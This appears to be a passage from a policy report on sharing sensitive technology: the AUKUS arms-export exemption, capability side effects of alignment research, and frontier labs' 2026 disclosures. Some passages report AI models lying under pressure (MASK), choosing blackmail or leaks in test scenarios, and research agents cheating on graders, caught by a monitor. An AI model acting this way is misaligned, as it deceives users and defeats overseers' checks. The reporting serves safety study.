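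The arrangement gives each side much of what it wanted, because the partners can adapt the aircraft to their own wars while the United States keeps the code. But the laboratory is on an American base, and the partners still depend on the United States for changes to the main software.

That dependence became a public issue in March 2025, when two allies said they were reconsidering their fighter plans amid tension with Washington. The Pentagon said the F-35 had no "kill switch" to disable it remotely (Breaking Defense, 2025). An analyst in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) pointed out that delaying software updates could still make a fleet unusable eventually. Lockheed also holds key rights to technical data, according to TWZ's *You don't need a kill switch to hobble exported F-35s* (2025). Lockheed replied that it gives customers all the systems and data they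 need to keep their aircraft flying. That may be true while relations are good, but Britain had wanted the code in case they worsened.

### The AUKUS exemption

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its best-known project will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The three countries also collaborate on other technologies, including undersea systems, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and AI. Under the ordinary arms export rules, American companies would have needed approval for much of the technical data they sent to the allies, and an Australian company would have needed further approval to pass the data to a British one.

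The countries had tried to avoid this before, in 2007, when the United States signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia to allow licence-free exchange between approved organisations. The US Senate didn't approve the treaties until 2010, and companies made little use of them, partly because of their exclusions and paperwork.

In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to create a new exemption if both allies had export controls comparable to American ones and gave American companies a similar exemption. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), an interim rule, put it into effect on 1 September 2024. Authorised users in the three countries no longer need a licence to exchange most military equipment, technical data and services. The exemption also covers classified items if users follow the rules for protecting them.

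In Australia and Britain, a company or institution applies to become an authorised user, and both its own government and the US State Department check it. American companies must register with the department, while US government agencies qualify automatically. Users must keep records, and the usual penalties for illegal exports still apply.

Suppose an American company wants to send the design of a drone's flight controls to a company in Adelaide. It checks that the recipient is authorised and that the design is not on the list of exclusions, then sends the file and records the transfer. The Adelaide company may pass the design to an authorised user in Britain without American approval, but would need that approval to send it to Japan. No official has to look at the design for the transfers to Adelaide and Britain, whereas an F-35 licence application would have described it before it left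 the United States.

Australia tightened its own law to qualify for the exemption. Since March 2025 it has been an offence to supply certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside Australia without a permit, with exceptions for fundamental research and for citizens of certain friendly countries. An Australian laboratory may now be able to share a military design more easily with an approved colleague in Boston, but may need a permit to show the same design to a Chinese doctoral student in its own building.

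### What still needs a licence

The State Department keeps the exceptions on its Excluded Technology List. The 2024 version included:

- missile technology covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, but no longer the flight controls of drones
- anti-tamper technology, which makes it harder to take a weapon apart and learn how it works
- sonar arrays and other underwater sensors that detect ships and submarines
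- classified countermeasures, such as jamming, and methods of defeating them
- classified electronic equipment for gathering intelligence
- launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles
- design methods, engineering analysis and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines

The submarine entry restricts the same three kinds of knowledge that the F-35 programme withheld from bidders. In both cases, the US government was more willing to share a design than the understanding behind it. The exemption does not cover information on the submarines' nuclear reactors, because separate atomic energy law and agreements govern it.

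The department first proposed the list in May 2024 and revised it that August and again in December 2025. In August it dropped a separate exclusion for source code, along with limits on some night-vision technology, and it added the intelligence equipment after consulting the Pentagon. Dropping the source code exclusion did not entitle Britain to the F-35's code. The exemption removes the need for a licence but does not oblige anyone to share, so the Pentagon can still refuse.

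Several companies and organisations complained in 2024 that the exemption applied only within the territory of the three AUKUS countries. A contractor repairing equipment for Australian forces deployed elsewhere could still need a licence. The State Department responded to this in its final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 30 December 2025. The accounting firm KPMG (2025) notes that the rule adds an exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces. It also changes the faster licensing process for Australia, Britain and Canada, and updates the list to align with international partners. *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that the department answered public comments in the rule's preamble.

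### Does the list exclude too much?

Critics argue that the list excludes the technology the partners most need. AUKUS is supposed to speed up joint work on undersea systems, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, but the exemption doesn't cover sonar arrays, much missile technology or classified countermeasures. These critics say it mainly helps companies exchange ordinary parts, which they could already do by applying for a licence and waiting.

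The US government responds that the list affects a minority of cases. According to the State Department, the list made 18 per cent of licence requests in a three-month period ineligible for the exemption. The Australian government estimated in 2024 that the exemption would cover more than 70 per cent of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed an ITAR licence. The State Department also argues that some technology requires case-by-case review, such as equipment that uses data from the US National Security Agency, because its sensitivity depends on the item. Excluded items can still go to the allies with a licence, and the department must process those applications faster where practicable.

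These figures do not refute the critics, because a request for a bracket counts as much as one for a sonar array. The critics could be right about the most advanced projects even if the exemption works well for most trade. To judge their claim, one would need to know how many AUKUS projects had to wait for a licence and for how long. The revisions suggest that the department responds to complaints, at least about source code, drones or support for deployed forces. But it has kept the exclusions that matter most for submarines, where a leak could help an adversary find American vessels too.

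### Checking each transfer or each partner

When a government licenses each transfer, an official can consider the information and the recipient together and attach conditions. The government also learns who has received what. But the work grows with the number of transfers, and small companies are the least able to handle it. With a standing permission, the government does most of the checking at the start, when it approves the users. After that, each sender has to judge whether an item is on the list.

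A mistake under a standing permission can also spread further before anyone notices. Exporters used the F-35's umbrella licence for more than 400,000 exports in 20 months, far more than officials could have reviewed individually, and the inspector general doubted that anyone was checking them properly. AUKUS users must keep records, which help protect technology only if someone reads them.

Unexpected results are even harder to handle. Under individual licences, a new finding generally stays where it is until an official approves its release, whereas the AUKUS exemption lets authorised users share a new military finding at once unless it fits an entry on the list. Suppose engineers working on a quieter underwater drone discover a way to track submarines without sonar. If no entry describes the method, they can lawfully send it to hundreds of approved users before the State Department can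 amend the list. They could wait and warn their government, but the exemption does not require them to.

A standing permission also has to be worth the effort of using it. Only three of the 46 eligible American companies had used the F-35's umbrella licence by 2006, because it covered one project and required its own record-keeping systems. Approval under AUKUS covers all of a user's eligible trade with the three countries, so more organisations have a reason to join. A small laboratory that expects to share one or two designs may still find it easier to apply for a licence.

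## Alignment findings that also raise AI capabilities

The AUKUS governments can put a sonar array on a list because engineers can describe one in a few lines, but alignment findings are harder to list. A training method that stops a language model from insulting its users may also make it better at writing software, and often the same code does both. Researchers use the term "capability externality" for a capability gain that is a side effect of safety work. How freely rivals could pool alignment research depends partly on how large these gains are and whether anyone can measure them before sharing the results.

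### Training on human feedback

Most of the argument has been about one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It picks up a lot of knowledge this way but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce five more, as if it were continuing an exam paper. RLHF usually corrects this in three steps:

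1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings.
3. The first model writes many new answers, the second scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety researchers wanted a way to train models on people's rankings of answers because some goals, such as being honest without being rude, are easier to recognise than to define. But people also rank correct and complete answers above poor ones, so this training makes a model more useful.

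In 2022, OpenAI showed how large this effect could be when it applied the method to its GPT-3 models and called the result InstructGPT. Human raters compared the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though the smaller model probably knew less and the training lowered scores on some academic tests.

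### Christiano and his critics

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, defended his work on it in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and he did not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. But he thought the harm from faster AI progress was small. He argued that imitating good answers, the first of the three steps, worked nearly as well commercially, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway by the time it became more important. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities overall, since they were few and were not trying to speed up AI progress. Avoiding RLHF might only let unused potential build up until someone else exploited it.

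One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and already had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The critic estimated that it had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and blamed it for a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal. OpenAI had released one version trained on selected answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them. Other commenters pointed out that the two might have differed in other ways. Christiano thought the public had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

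The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its aggressive replies in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the simpler methods were a poor substitute. The inference is fair, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

The disagreement narrowed when the two put numbers on it. The critic's figure of 10 billion dollars was 2 to 5 per cent of the critic's own estimate of world investment in AI that year. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, AI with roughly human-level general ability would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. All of these figures are guesses that no experiment could test, because they depend on what other companies would have done.

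Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, his work did little for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. He is right, but this applies to capabilities too, so his defence works only if developing RLHF earlier helped safety more than it sped up AI. He conceded that the best argument against his work's impact was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the method.

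### Interpretability and evaluations

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can raise capability by showing engineers what to copy or correct. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and repeat what followed it. In 2022 a team mostly at Stanford used a test based on this mechanism to find out why a rival type of model was worse at language, then designed a component, H3, that narrowed the gap.

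Alignment findings can also raise capabilities through training data. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that steered a model away from flattery by adjusting its internal representations as it wrote, then used the resulting answers as training examples. In principle, someone who found an internal pattern linked to careless arithmetic could use the same method to reduce a model's arithmetic errors. The evidence for capability gains is weaker here than for RLHF, and many interpretability findings only describe how a single model works.

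Evaluations can raise capabilities through elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Testers need these techniques to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because an attacker would try hard too, but the same techniques can improve ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Evaluators find the instruction useful, and the developers of some reasoning models have built it into their products.

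A good test also gives developers a target for improving their models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers now commonly use it to measure how capable a model is.

### Correlating safety scores with capability

Arguments about side effects can go on indefinitely, so in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to measure which safety tests a developer could pass just by building a more capable model. The developer could then advertise the result as progress on safety.

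They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After rescaling each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation. A model's capability score is its position along that component:

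Capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

If there were only two tests, and models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, each test would have a weight of 1/√2. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.8 above in medicine would score (1.2 + 0.8)/√2, or about 1.41.

Next, they compared the models' capability scores with their scores on a safety test, where higher meant safer:

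Capability correlation = Spearman correlation of capability scores and safety scores

Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores put them in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank as follows, with 1 the best:

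| Model | Capability | Ethics quiz | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

For the ethics quiz, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For flattery they add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. More capable models tend to do better on the quiz but flatter users more.

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety tests they examined correlated strongly with capability. They counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

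| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understands long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Gives good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Refuses harmful requests despite tricks (three jailbreak tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
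| Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Does not flatter the user (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on tests of what a model knows mostly correlated with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave mostly did not. Ren and colleagues warned against relying on that distinction without measuring, and concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety research is distinct from capability research. They also called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, which goes beyond their data. The high correlation between MT-Bench scores and capability shows that this conversation test is a poor measure of alignment, and many alignment theorists would accept that.

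### Limits of the correlation

Partners deciding whether to share a safety finding need to know whether it has a capability externality, meaning that it also makes models more capable. The correlation shows only that more capable models score better on some safety tests. A method that reduced flattery could also improve a model's programming, even though the flattery test has a correlation of −0.67. Another method could raise the ethics score by teaching a model some moral philosophy, without improving its other abilities. To test for an externality, researchers have to train the same model with and without the method, then compare the two versions on capability tests.

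A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, can help compare ways of improving the calibration of a single model. But because it combines calibration with how often the model is right, it mostly tracks accuracy across different models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

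Correlations also depend on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, first compared seven models on two safety tests and found an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between this rate and capability was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the relationship may not have changed. Ren and colleagues' correlations of 0.8 or more would probably hold with a different set of models, but their moderate ones might not.

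The study also left out interpretability and the detection of hidden backdoors, which had no well-established tests. Partners therefore have no measured correlation with capabilities to consult for some of the research they might want to share.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Several newer tests try to separate behaviour from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral factual questions to establish what they "believed", then put them in situations that gave them a reason to say something else. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's earlier answer. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

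*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents turn to unsafe behaviour, found almost no relationship between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality, with a correlation of about 0.10. A comparison within model families gave a similar result. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply abstract human rights to people's lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

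The safety tests that don't track capability also don't all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed Ren and colleagues' data and found that most of these tests correlated only weakly with each other, except for the three on jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar capability differed in safety depending on which company made them, so developers' decisions may matter a good deal.

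These results are some evidence that models will not come to behave safely just by improving. They give partners a reason to want alignment research, but they do not show that its findings are harmless to share, which would require an experiment on the alignment methods themselves.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to improve alignment and checked how this affected capability. They studied ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

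Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted the code to a monitor for approval. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and shared it with all five agents. The agents kept trying for up to 48 hours. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for flattery and the highest was for exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

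The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was partly luck because it was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods did work on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitoring program found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the attempts, none of which became a reported method.

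The side effects on capability were small or negative. General knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, and school mathematics scores did so for seven. The ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. However, each capability test had only 200 to 300 questions, and the check was designed to reject methods that caused large losses. It could miss a drop of about 11 points, so it could presumably also miss a modest gain. Chen and colleagues did not measure programming or scientific research, which would matter more to a rival than school mathematics.

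The limited evidence therefore suggests that the methods themselves are fairly safe to share. The agents are riskier to share because they work by trying to raise a score, and that score need not measure safety. A developer could replace the deception tests with programming tests and leave most of the system unchanged. Anthropic has published the software, and each agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, compared with the 150 dollars the human researchers received.

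An earlier experiment was already close to capability research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is an alignment problem because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The agents were scored on the share of the strong model's potential performance that the training recovered, and they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. A method that gets more performance out of a model trained on poor labels could be useful to any developer, even one with no interest in alignment.

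The agents may even be better suited to capability research than to alignment research. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but a rare kind of deception might appear only after days of work or have no test at all. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Mistakes in capability research would usually show up sooner because the product would not work.

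However, training a leading model takes far more computing than half an hour on one chip. Ren and colleagues found that capability is very closely correlated with the amount of computing, and sharing the agents' software does not give a partner more chips. A leading developer probably has comparable tools already. The software would most help a partner with computing power but few experienced researchers, and that partner might be the rival others worry about.

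### Four risks of working with a rival

Side effects on capability are only one reason to hesitate before cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues, who wrote in April 2025 with the United States and China mainly in mind, described four risks:

- **Advancing the frontier.** Joint safety research could make the most capable AI systems in the world more capable, which may be dangerous whoever benefits.
- **Helping a rival more than oneself.** A country in the lead could let the other catch up, through the results or through the knowledge and resources it provides for the project.
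- **Exposing secrets.** Research on whether AI could attack a power grid, for example, may require details of how the grid works.
- **Giving an opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a flaw in jointly built software, or misuse computers that others have provided.

Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, created with American investment in 1998, has been cited as an example of how foreign research ventures can help another country's industry. In 2015 a team there invented residual networks, a design that advanced AI worldwide, and the laboratory's first director later founded a Chinese AI company.

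The researchers then judged how serious each risk would be in four areas of safety work. Their ratings are preliminary and based on reasoning, without measurements.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival more | Exposing secrets | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
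| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification** means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing a developer used to train it or whether it used a particular dataset. This usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it should not make the system better. Partners can also agree in advance on what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, allows members to fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The greater dangers are that inspectors see a data centre's security systems, or that a partner builds a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Developing the tools publicly and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second danger.

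Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They mostly record what everyone already knows. Writing a standard gives nobody access to a model, although countries use standards to favour their own companies.

**Infrastructure** includes shared research computers and software for running tests. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Sharing it does make it easier for partners to notice what a rival is doing on it.

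Evaluations can reveal elicitation techniques, and tests for biological or cyber weapons require sensitive expertise. Joint testing may also give a rival access to the model. Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore considered verification and protocols easier to cooperate on, without ruling out the other two.

### Are verification and protocols really easier?

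Bucknall and colleagues' judgement about protocols is sound but partly true by definition. Partners who write down only what they all know reveal no secrets, but they also learn little, and the study deliberately did not assess how much benefit each area would bring. More specific standards are more useful but also reveal more. A detailed standard for protecting a model's parameters could show a rival where existing defences are weak, which is why Bucknall and colleagues recommend sharing only general procedures.

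The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent for cooperation on verification, but the American and Soviet scientists needed only one number from each nuclear test, its explosive yield. Someone who checks how a developer trained a model may need to know much more, including details of its chips and data centres. Bucknall and colleagues also acknowledge that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour could uncover properties its developers had missed. Their low risk rating fits checks on a known quantity better than it fits the full range of work they include under verification.

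Their ratings for evaluations may be out of date. In 2025 they reasoned that testing a system does not improve it, except indirectly when developers chase high scores. Chen and colleagues built agents that chase scores automatically and cheaply, and that need good tests to work at all. It is useful to give such agents a shared test for deception to aim at, but dangerous to give them one for skill in virology or hacking. Partners could now speed up a rival's work by providing a reliable way to measure progress, even if they reveal no elicitation technique.

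More seriously, none of the four areas covers research on training methods or interpretability. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as a safety technique with side effects on capability but do not rate cooperation on such techniques. Partners who limited themselves to verification and protocols would avoid most of the dispute over RLHF but would do little alignment research.

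## What AI developers and governments share and withhold now

In late 2026, the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both had results that could have helped a competitor or an attacker. Each mostly decided for itself what to release, and they did not always make the same choice.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed employee surveys, staffing and computing records, and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice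 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

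Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an account of what had doubled the pace of its research would help any competitor. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive Anthropic had. Even the full evidence might not have been conclusive, because much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Still, readers must largely trust METR's judgement, including its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted METR's conclusions but regretted the redactions.

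Withholding text can also change how the public part reads. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

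Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) reached a firmer conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment and had read only the public, redacted text, and it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

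The rules for outside evaluators have become clearer in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February report in which Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published. METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

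In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, comparable to the access its own risk staff have. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can therefore remove much of the support for METR's verdict, even though it cannot suppress the verdict itself.

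Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends letting evaluators see unpublished safety information and publish their reasoned conclusions, as a substitute for full publication. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company but also leaves them free to work with its competitors. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well, so a leak from one small organisation could expose several companies.

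### OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November, less than three weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published a record of its own progress. Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained the decision in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

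The figures measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a language model predicts text before developers train it to act as an assistant. For each piece of text, or token, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

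OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

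A competitor can learn from these numbers how fast OpenAI is improving, and roughly where an unreleased internal model stands, but not how OpenAI made the improvements. This record is therefore less sensitive than an account of which research tools worked. It also made OpenAI look good, so publishing it may have hurt the company less than Pachocki implied.

Outsiders cannot easily check the record, because the test used OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thought the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admitted the sample was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the scores. Mowshowitz doubted that the acceleration was an artefact but noted a different limitation. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses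 despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training.

Several people contrasted OpenAI's openness with Anthropic's redactions, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their figures too. Anthropic published its figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanked OpenAI for data that companies rarely share and said he was "responding in kind".

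Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted assessment already contained such figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had withheld a month earlier, which would suggest the company was less worried about the information itself than about being the only one to reveal it. Whether or not he was right, OpenAI's disclosure made it harder for Anthropic to argue that such figures had to stay secret.

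Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A company that had reached an agreed limit could keep improving its models at that stage without changing its measured loss. Partners who want to use such limits to slow each other down would therefore have to disclose more than the loss.

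Anthropic has also published some measurements of its own choosing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much AI research the company's AI systems carry out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Companies may agree more easily on numbers like these than on sharing the evidence behind them.

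### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed much more closely on what to do about a discovery that could help attackers. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a line of code won't remove them.

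The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares this joint announcement with one that the NSA issued alone on the same day. The three bodies together saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA on its own described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

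The companies have not named any algorithm, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did say that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics that experts chose to withstand future quantum computers. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

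The statement gives defenders a practical instruction without explaining how to carry out an attack. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read it as strongly suggesting that encryption was not about to collapse. But the companies also told attackers that there was something to find and, by ruling out the new standards, roughly where to look. The influenza researchers had a similar problem in 2011, because merely announcing that H5N1 could spread between ferrets encouraged others to try. The companies had a better reason to reveal that much, because organisations seldom replace working encryption unless someone tells them it is unsafe.

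Vagueness also hinders defenders, because a bank that cannot replace all its systems at once does not know which to replace first. Bitcoin, for instance, relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and The Rupture Brief points out that the companies did not say whether their findings affect it.

Other countries rely on the same cryptography, but the companies mention reporting the weaknesses only to the United States. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other governments have not fixed. No public evidence shows that it has used these findings this way. Allies still have reason to want the details, or at least an independent assessment of the danger.

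In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Two or three days later, the companies issued a statement that did not announce a pause. They argued that the research gives defenders time, and that people come to trust cryptographic systems when repeated attempts to break them fail.

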